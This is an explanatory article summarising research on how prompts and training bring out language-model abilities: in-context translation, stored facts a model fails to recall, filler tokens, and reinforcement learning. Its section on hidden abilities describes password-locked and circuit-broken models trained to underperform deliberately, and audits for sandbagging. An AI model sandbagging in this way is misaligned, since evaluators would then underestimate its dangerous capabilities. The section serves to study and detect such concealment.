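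The map could be partly a by-product of attention, since words that repeatedly appear side by side may end up with similar activations whether or not the model uses the similarity. Park and colleagues have some preliminary evidence that the model does use it, because changing the activations along the map's directions affected the predictions. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that such representations were "largely inert" when a different task required them. Leading reasoning models often did much better than models with public weights, though they did not completely solve the test. Removing the written reasoning sometimes helped one of these reasoning models and consistently hurt another. A model therefore seems able to use what it picks up from a prompt in this way for fewer purposes than what it learned in training.

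### A language from a book

A few pairs of sentences can't teach a model French, as Reynolds and McDonell pointed out, but a whole book of them might teach it something. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues tested this with Kalamang, a Papuan language that linguists have only recently documented. They chose it because language models had not seen it in training. They put material from a Kalamang grammar book into the prompt and asked models to translate.

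*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) gives the early results for English into Kalamang. The scores are in ChrF, which compares short runs of characters with those in a reference translation and ranges from 0 to 100. Tanzer and colleagues' system scored 45.8 with only part of the book in its prompt at a time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had room for the whole book, scored 59.1 and beat the human score. This is less impressive than it sounds because the human was not a fluent speaker, but the model had known no Kalamang and had clearly picked up a good deal of it.

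A grammar book contains explanations, such as how the language marks the object of a verb, and example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two to see which the model was using. They tested a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 100 sentences and scored the translations with ChrF++, a stricter measure that also takes word order into account:

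| In the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's examples with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the examples, which made up less than a fifth of the book. Adding the explanations to the best version of the examples raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 0.7 points and lowered the score into English by 0.3. A selection of example sentences about 800 tokens long scored 38.9 into Kalamang, higher than the whole book. The explanations alone doubled the score into Kalamang, but a plain word list scored higher.

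Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models can make effective use of grammatical explanations when they translate. This shows that the model did not learn Kalamang the way a linguist would, by reading rules and applying them. It did learn from the examples in the prompt, though people sometimes take the finding to mean otherwise. The model had no Kalamang to retrieve, and the examples raised its score from 12.7 to 34.7 when it translated into English.

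The scores also kept rising as the prompt grew, which should not happen if examples only identify a task. With the book's example sentences and a word list, the model scored 34.7 in both directions. Another 400 sentence pairs raised the score to 40.7 for translation into Kalamang and 46.6 for translation into English. The model had almost certainly identified the task after more than a thousand pairs. In Min and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, eight demonstrations were about enough, because the models had already learned what those tasks required.

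The researchers also trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which changed its weights. Its translations into Kalamang scored within 0.2 points of those from Gemini, which had the whole book in its prompt. So prompting worked about as well as training here, although the comparison is between different models.

Still, a score in the thirties means a rough translation, and much of that score may come from vocabulary. Translating is a familiar task, and the prompt mostly supplied facts about one language. The model made better use of grammar in a different test, where it had to pick out a real Kalamang sentence from versions with the words rearranged. In this test, a compact list of the language's typical features, such as its word order, helped more than the whole book did, by up to 8%. The way the book explains grammar may therefore have been part of the problem,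 since its author wrote it to describe the language to linguists, not to teach people to speak it.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, and further training may change how well a model uses such material. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to this problem. Its Kalamang prompts are much shorter than a book. Each contains dictionary entries for the sentence being translated, up to five translated sentences with similar words, a relevant passage from the grammar and a line about the language's family. Because the prompt supplies the vocabulary and rules, the training can improve the general skill of using them. The word "elicits" in the title implies that the model already had this skill, but a higher translation score can't establish that, because the score would also rise if the training had taught the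 skill from scratch.

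## Why models fail to state facts they have stored

Models often answer questions wrongly even when there is good evidence that they have stored the relevant fact. This is a problem for the view that prompts retrieve what a model already has. Facts should be the best case for that view, since nobody can work out something like where a band first played. If a prompt were simply a query to a store of facts, any clear question about a stored fact should get the right answer.

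### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

To show that a model has stored a fact it does not state, researchers need a measure of knowledge other than the answers it gives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Inside-Out*. They collect plausible answers to a question, some right and some wrong, and use the model to score each one. They define the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher.

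The researchers measure expressed knowledge with scores from the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the answer itself or the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. They measure internal knowledge with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is right. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the tested facts itself. Knowledge counts as hidden when the internal measure is higher than every measure of expressed knowledge.

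One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
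| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer ranks above the wrong one in three pairs when answers are ranked by their probability, in five when they are ranked by the probability of "True", and in all eight when they are ranked by the probe's score.

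The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. Internal knowledge exceeded expressed knowledge for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

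For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases could be luck. The models gave no correct answer to 56% of the questions, so the probe succeeded on roughly one in six of these. A random ranking would do equally well if there were only six candidates, as in the Volvo example, but much worse if there were dozens. The 40% gap is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the correct answer ranking first.

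The probe also had an easier task than the model, since it only had to recognise a correct answer it was given. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among those the models had produced raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the candidates always included the correct answer, accuracy reached 32.0%. So the main obstacle was often getting the model to produce the right answer at all.

### Encoded but not recalled

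Outsiders can't use probes on the leading commercial models because the developers don't let them see the models' activations. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used only questions to measure which facts models had stored. It tested 13 models on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of another band formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has encoded it, the researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name, and let it continue. A second test gives the same passage but ends with a question. To test recall, they ask four questions without the passage. Two are direct questions that ask for the bassist, in different words, and two are reverse questions that ask which band Paterson helped to form. The model answers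 everything eight times, and the rules are:

- A fact is encoded if the model is right more than half the time on at least one of the two tests with the passage.
- A fact is known if the model is right more than half the time on every one of the four questions.

The researchers ran the encoding tests without thinking, so that a model couldn't reason its way to the answer. They ran the four questions both with and without it. The table gives shares of all facts for some of the models:

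| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The best models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, so most of their errors were failures of recall. Larger Gemma models had encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but the share of facts they had encoded and could not recall was also larger.

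Part of the gap comes from the scoring rules, which make it easier for a fact to count as encoded than as known. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each of the four questions would count as knowing only about 72% of the facts (0.92⁴). But a substantial gap remains even on the two direct questions, which are the easier half of the test. GPT-5 passed both for only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

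A fact's rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-read pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-read ones. A model that is bad at recalling obscure facts may therefore have stored more of them than its answers suggest.

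Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall success rates in any of 104 comparisons when they reworded the questions. Individual answers could still have changed, as they did in Faghih and colleagues' tests, where overall success rates usually changed little. Both versions of the questions were also clear, unlike some of the early hand-written prompts for BERT.

### The reversal curse

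Reversing the question had a larger effect. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly but 74% when asked in reverse. Berglund and colleagues had already found that models trained on sentences like "A is B" often cannot say what B is, a failure they named the reversal curse.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall and that the models had learned the association in both directions. They tested this by turning the same questions into multiple-choice ones with four options. Nine of the 13 models then did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

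The multiple-choice result shows that the weights contain enough information to identify the right answer, but not whether the model stored the fact in one direction or both. For example, a model might have learned that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club without learning a link from the club back to the band. Asked which band first played there, it may have no way to reach the answer. If the prompt lists Oasis as an option, the model can start from "Oasis" and follow the link it does have. With either kind of storage, the same model can succeed or fail depending on what the prompt gives it to start from.

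Thinking also raised GPT-5's recall more on reverse questions (19 percentage points) than on direct ones (12). This nearly closed the gap, perhaps because the model could write down candidate bands and then choose among them.

### Does completing the passage prove storage?

The estimate that leading models encode 95–98% of the facts depends on the assumption that a model can complete a passage only if it has stored the fact. The passages were about a hundred words long and full of clues, so a model might sometimes guess the missing name. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that could be guessed, but they left most of these judgements to another language model. Gemma 3 1B completed few of the passages, so the clues did not simply give the answers away, but a more capable model could still make better use of them. The ideal check would be to train a second GPT-5 on everything except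 the passages, which is impractical for a test of this kind.

An experiment with much smaller clues shows how guessing and recall can mix. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Random first tokens made the models less accurate, so the gains did not come merely from starting the answer for them.

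However, the first token is a clue. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without having stored anything about those games. The researchers therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones, which they got by swapping first tokens between questions with the same type of answer, such as a city. They also matched the correct and wrong tokens by the probability the model had assigned them. If a first token only narrows the possibilities, the model should complete "L" as "London" as confidently as it completes "P" as "Paris".

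The four models in this test continued the correct start of an answer more confidently than the wrong start for 60–67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the models had stored something about the answers, but they could still have been guessing on many questions. The wrong start made Llama 3.1 8B change its answer about as often as the correct one did (78% and 74%), usually to a wrong answer of the right type. The test used questions for which the correct start had not been among the model's likely first tokens, and guessing was the greatest worry in these cases.

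Calderon and colleagues have some evidence that their test measures more than guessing. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Such a large difference would be surprising if completing the passage had little to do with storage, though the second group may just have been harder in every way. The 95–98% figure is probably somewhat too high, but the conclusion that models often fail to recall stored facts doesn't depend on the exact number.

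### Thinking about questions that need no reasoning

It is easy to see why writing out the working helps with arithmetic, but less obvious why it should help with a question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?", where there is nothing to derive. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off without changing the weights.

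One study compared models with and without thinking by sampling up to 100 answers per question and measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. The advantage from thinking persisted and often grew as k increased. If thinking only made the model settle on answers it already gave fairly often, the advantage should have shrunk, because the model without thinking would eventually produce those answers too. For Qwen3-32B, thinking nearly doubled the score on a set of hard factual questions at some values of k. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts was probably not the main reason thinking helped.

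To test whether the content of the thinking mattered, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length as the original. Compared with switching thinking off, this raised accuracy from 0.206 to 0.262 on the hard questions and from 0.457 to 0.554 on an easier set. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain didn't come merely from putting the model into thinking mode.

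On nearly the same questions, ordinary thinking gave an accuracy of 0.279 and 0.569, so the meaningless text provided most of the benefit with one attempt per question. But when all values of k were considered together, no amount of meaningless text that the researchers added fully matched ordinary thinking. On the hard questions, the gains increased until the text reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

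For example, the model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, it answered 2019. With thinking, it correctly answered 2018, although its written thoughts only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run. Repeating "Let me think." also produced 2018, but writing it once did not. The averages over 2,000 questions are stronger evidence than this one example, which could be chance.

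### What happens in filler text

Filler is text with no useful content, such as rows of dots or "Let me think." It can help because each filler token passes through all the model's layers, where attention gives it access to the question and earlier filler. The model can then use the activations computed at those tokens when it produces the answer. Filler lets the model do more computation in parallel, but the model can't carry out a longer chain of steps unless it writes down intermediate results, such as a running total.

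Earlier studies had mostly found that filler did not help unless models were specially trained to use it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's chain of thought with dots and saw no benefit. Pfau and colleagues then got small transformers to use filler, but only after training them on suitable examples. Goyal and colleagues found that special pause tokens helped when models were pretrained with them, but gave mixed results when added only in finetuning.

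More recent models can use filler without such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested several large models, including DeepSeek V3. They put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose on all four kinds of task:

| Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% | 72% |
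| Recall two facts and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% | 24% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters, such as the last letter of an Indian state's capital | 61% | 70% |
| Solve a short system of equations, with no facts to recall | 31% | 61% |

Filler helped most on the equations, so it seems to help with computation in general, not just recall. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, because the model processes it before reading the question.

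The activations at the filler tokens contained the steps of the calculation. The researchers read them with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if it were the last layer. For tungsten and carbon, the atomic numbers are 74 and 6, and the sum is 80. In problems like this, the first number tended to appear near the start of the filler and the second one later. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing. In those cases the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them, which nobody could tell from the answer alone.

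To check that the model used these activations, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied what attention reads at the filler positions from the first question into the second. With a hundred dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking for the second question, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer. The model's answer therefore depended partly on the filler positions and partly on other parts of the prompt.

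Nobody has established why the older models could not do this. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training models to think may teach them to use the extra tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3 had no reinforcement learning for chains of thought. Size alone doesn't explain it either, since a Qwen model with 480 billion weights gained only a little on the letter task and nothing on addition.

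### Recalling one fact by way of others

When models think about a factual question, they often write down related facts. To see whether these help, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking and removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer. They then gave the list to the same model with thinking switched off. For comparison, they gave it meaningless text of about the same length. Pass@k was much higher with the facts than with the meaningless text, and the facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming.

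In the researchers' example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking switched off, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered Birendra with thinking off when the researchers gave it a list of the other nine kings. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

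This resembles the test in which a model completes a Wikipedia passage. The tenth king's name usually follows a list of the first nine, so by recalling the list, the model gives itself a prompt close to its training text. On the text-retrieval view, such a prompt should help. But the model had to construct it from other facts in its weights, and a plain question had not been enough to produce the answer.

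The researchers did not remove the answers completely, since they kept facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question. When they removed every mention of it, the benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still worked better than meaningless text.

Related facts can also mislead the model when they are false. The researchers used a model with web search to check each fact in the thinking text. On the hard questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question, and attempts with false facts still did worse.

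The comparison doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because both might result from the same early mistake. Inserting false facts and checking whether the answers change would be a more convincing test. Still, the experiment with the extracted lists shows that facts in the context affect the answer, so false ones probably do too.

### Asking a model to think step by step

Even a user who can't switch a model's individual activations can ask it to think. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to factual questions for four models that already think by default. Accuracy rose in every comparison, but by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. On trivia questions, for example, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rose from 60.1% to 61.2%. The same words slightly lowered three models' scores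 on mathematics and raised GPT-5.2's.

Ma and Hewitt think reinforcement learning had taught the models to reason well about mathematics but not to search their own memory, which left room for the prompt to help. The prompt's gain was small, which fits this explanation only loosely. Making three of the models skip their thinking had a far larger effect than the prompt, lowering their factual scores by 6.9 points on average.

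The phrase may also help less with models not trained to think. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, asking Gemma models for a chain of thought made them more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to be right consistently. We would expect this if the prompt mainly made their answers more varied. In models trained to think, thinking improved both measures.

Ma and Hewitt also trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on trivia questions, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on real Google searches, which were not part of the training. Its thinking became only slightly longer and did not look better to a human reader. Often the model reached the right answer sooner. The text that best helps a model recall a fact may therefore not look like good reasoning, which fits the finding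 that even "Let me think." can help.

### From question to answer, layer by layer

A model takes several steps to retrieve a fact, even without thinking or filler. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed this process in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 36 layers, using questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" They tried to separate information about the country in the question from information about the continent the model was moving towards, using the activations at the end of the question.

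To isolate the first, the researchers took the difference between the activations for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and subtracted the part that distinguished continents. The remaining direction correctly indicated which of the two countries was in the question at every layer, including for wordings they had not used to find it.

Editing the activations along this direction to remove or reverse the difference between the countries lowered the model's preference for the right continent more than random edits of the same size did, but only at layers 28 to 36. The information about the country was therefore present from the start, long before it detectably affected the answer in this test.

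The answer formed gradually. By layer 21, the activations were closer to the correct continent than to the other country's continent for 70% of the questions (chance is 50%). This share rose to 82% at layer 26, 97% at layer 28 and 100% at layer 33. So the answer was still forming when the edits began to have an effect. Reversing the direction at layer 32 also pushed later activations towards the wrong continent.

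The effects were limited, though. Removing the difference at layer 32 changed none of the 96 answers, and reversing it changed only 15. Replacing all the activations at that point with those from the other country's question changed every answer, so the difference carried only part of what the model used. Wei and colleagues did not find the same pattern of stages when they tested two other models on a related task. In Gemma, the stages partly overlapped, and in Llama, such edits had no effect over any sustained range of layers. Countries and continents are also among the easiest facts to recall, so a model may process obscure facts differently.

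A database can return a record once it has the key, but these models retrieve a fact through a computation that runs through many layers. That computation can fail even when the model has been given the question and has stored the fact. A prompt can help by supplying related facts or room to compute, or hinder by starting the answer with the wrong token. For facts, then, retrieving what the model knows and changing what it computes are not alternatives, because a model may fail to state a stored fact unless the prompt changes the computation in the right way.

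## How to tell an ability brought out from an ability taught

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. If the model fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers didn't find a prompt that brings it out. The difference matters because a user with a better prompt or a few training examples could bring out an ability the model already has, while teaching it a new one takes much more information.

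### What a failed prompt means

Suppose a model fails a task 300 times in a row with the same prompt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Its success rate with this prompt is therefore probably below 1%, but its success rate with other prompts could be anything, so prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

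A model can fail for reasons that are hard to guess. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester whose prompts included such an introduction would have underestimated those models.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it does well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses the ability if some "reasonable" prompt gets the model to exhibit it. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not. By this standard, a prompt containing a Kalamang grammar book teaches the model some Kalamang. Many useful prompts are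 harder to classify. For example, the page of advice that GEPA generated about search queries contained both reminders and new information.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to look for dangerous abilities. Testers can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or they can finetune a model on the dangerous task. Prompting is convenient because testers can reuse the same model for many tests. Finetuning depends less on finding the right prompt, but if the finetuned model succeeds, the training may have taught it the ability.

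### Abilities hidden on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much of its ability a test has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this in 2024 by training capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers could use the password to see what such a password-locked model can do, then measure how much of that performance other methods recovered without it. Guessing a long enough password is hopeless, since even eight random letters allow about 2 × 10¹¹ possibilities.

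Finetuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that need long answers, such as programming and mathematics. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the finetuning must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a worked solution.

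Finetuning on one field of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, often even when the researchers had locked each field with a different password. But demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, recovered only part of the hidden performance. This is a problem for testing models that are better than people at a task, because people may not be able to write good demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to check answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it produced few correct solutions to reward.

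Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, activation steering and finetuning in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tested ordinary password-locked models and a more robust kind made with circuit breaking, which trains the model's activations as well as its answers to differ when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming, only finetuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Steering with function vectors had worked better on simple abilities that nobody had hidden, such as naming capitals.

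*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that starting a locked model's answer for it partly recovers the hidden ability. Supplying the first token of an answer also helps models recall facts.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also found prompting unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration consistently brought out the full performance of models with hidden abilities. The same training sometimes improved models whose abilities nobody had hidden, so a higher score after training did not show that someone had tampered with the model.

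### Planted and natural gaps

A planted lock can be simple, since the model only has to check for a password and then answer well or badly. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the reasons a model naturally fails to show an ability could depend on the prompt in much more complicated ways. They had also trained most of their models to do the tasks well before locking them, which may have made the hidden abilities unusually easy to bring out. Reinforcement learning also had an advantage, because a model imitating a weaker one still gives some correct answers to reward, while a model that fails naturally might never give any.

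To test whether it matters when a model is locked, the researchers trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. Models that learned the task under the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked after training on the task, though the amount was still small. Results from planted locks therefore probably make elicitation look easier than it is, but it is hard to say by how much because only a few natural cases are well understood.

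### Small changes with large effects

If a small amount of training greatly improves a model, the model probably already had most of what it needed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tested this by training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

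A weight stored as a 32-bit number can hold at most 32 bits, so 100 of them can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. That seems too little to hold a new ability to solve problems. But half the gap is not necessarily half the ability, because some of the gap may come from format. A pretrained model can solve a problem and still not write the answer in the form the grading software requires.

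The number of examples can be equally small. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, finetuning on 29 chains of thought from DeepSeek R1 gave the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights learned to imitate the style of reasoning and became better at predicting such text, but their reasoning performance improved little or got worse.

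The paper suggests that larger models may already have some general reasoning ability. They may instead learn more from each example. Training only 0.03% as many parameters also improved the large model substantially, so the difference isn't just that it has more weights to adjust. But it could still have learned more from each example, because a model that knows more mathematics can follow more of each worked solution. In that case, the 29 examples would have taught it something that the smaller models couldn't yet learn.

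### Counting the bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure of how much a model takes from its training examples. They treat a model as a way to compress the correct answers, or labels. A label to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.0145 bits at 0.99. The measure is

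excess description length = cost of the training labels, each counted before the model trains on it − cost of the same number of new labels under the final model

Suppose that there are ten yes-or-no labels. One model guesses the first and is then 99% sure of every correct answer. Another pays a full bit for each of the first five labels and half a bit for each of the next five, and with more training on the same examples it also ends up 99% sure. The last row shows what happens if the labels are random:

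| | Cost while learning | Cost under the final model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure after one label | 1.1 bits | 0.1 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Learns gradually | 7.5 bits | 0.1 bits | 7.4 bits |
| Random labels | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |

The first two models end up equally accurate, so a test of the final models could not distinguish them. But the gradual learner took more than seven times as much information from the examples. With random labels, a model can learn nothing that helps it predict new labels, so the excess is zero however long the training lasts.

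Eliciting an ability can take very little information, because the prompt only has to pick out a task the model already knows. If a model has a million stored programs, as Chollet's account suggests, specifying one takes about 20 bits, which a couple of tokens can carry. Specifying a new program could take far more.

A single total doesn't show whether training brought out an ability or taught it, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how the excess per example changes as the training set grows. In elicitation, it falls steadily, because the first examples produce most of the improvement. In teaching, it can rise first. Suppose a task has ten separate parts and each example illustrates one of them at random. The model needs about 29 examples on average to see all ten. Until then, it can't handle the missing parts, and new examples can still improve it a lot.

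In some of their experiments, the researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication before measuring a related task. This cut the amount of information the model needed for that task by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. The result is strong evidence that the measure works as intended, because the researchers knew they had supplied the missing skill. *Bits That Count* reports similar patterns across several families of models and kinds of task. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance.

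The measure depends on how the model is trained, so a method that adjusts the weights very gradually could make an existing ability look as if it had to be taught. Learning the answer format can also distort the early results. So far the theory covers only finetuning on labelled examples, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning will take more work. To judge whether reinforcement learning brings out an ability or teaches it, researchers have therefore used a cruder test, checking whether a model could already solve a problem if it had enough attempts.

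### Can the original model catch up?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model can improve at one attempt and get worse at many. In this invented example, training makes problem A much easier for the model but stops it from ever solving problem B:

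| | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without giving them new ways to reason.

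Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Guessing almost never produces a program that passes a set of tests. For mathematics, the researchers read the original model's written reasoning on 25 school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning.

They also checked whether the original model could have written the trained model's solutions. The original model gave those solutions about as high a probability as its own more likely ones, but they tested only two problems. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's chains of thought raised pass@k at every number of attempts, which suggests that the model had learned something new.

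### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is roughly 1/8, which puts pass@256 almost exactly at 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's answers on a few methods and make it lose others.

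In their experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, extending training from five passes through the problems to twenty raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. After training, the model could solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the original had solved, so the gain didn't show in the average.

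Some of these problems may have moved between solved and unsolved by luck. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem has about a 60% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row, so a second set of attempts could succeed without any learning. Researchers got better evidence by training only on problems with no success in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests.

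It is odd to say the model learned a new method, though, because the training had no correct solutions to those problems to reinforce. It could only make wrong solutions less likely, which left more probability for everything else the model might write. The correct solutions that then appeared must have come from what the model could already do. The gains from the paper's final method were also mostly small. The largest was three more problems solved on a 30-problem mathematics competition, where pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%.

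Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why a common form of reinforcement learning gets nothing from problems the model always fails. It scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (spread of rewards + a small constant)

If every attempt at a problem earns zero reward, every advantage is zero, and the reward doesn't indicate how to change the model. Cai and colleagues therefore added a teacher's worked solutions for about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, then continued with reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

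The model had gained new abilities according to the pass@k test, but so large an effect from so few examples looks more like elicitation by the standards of *Bits That Count*. Both descriptions may be partly right, since a worked solution can show a model how to combine steps it already knows.

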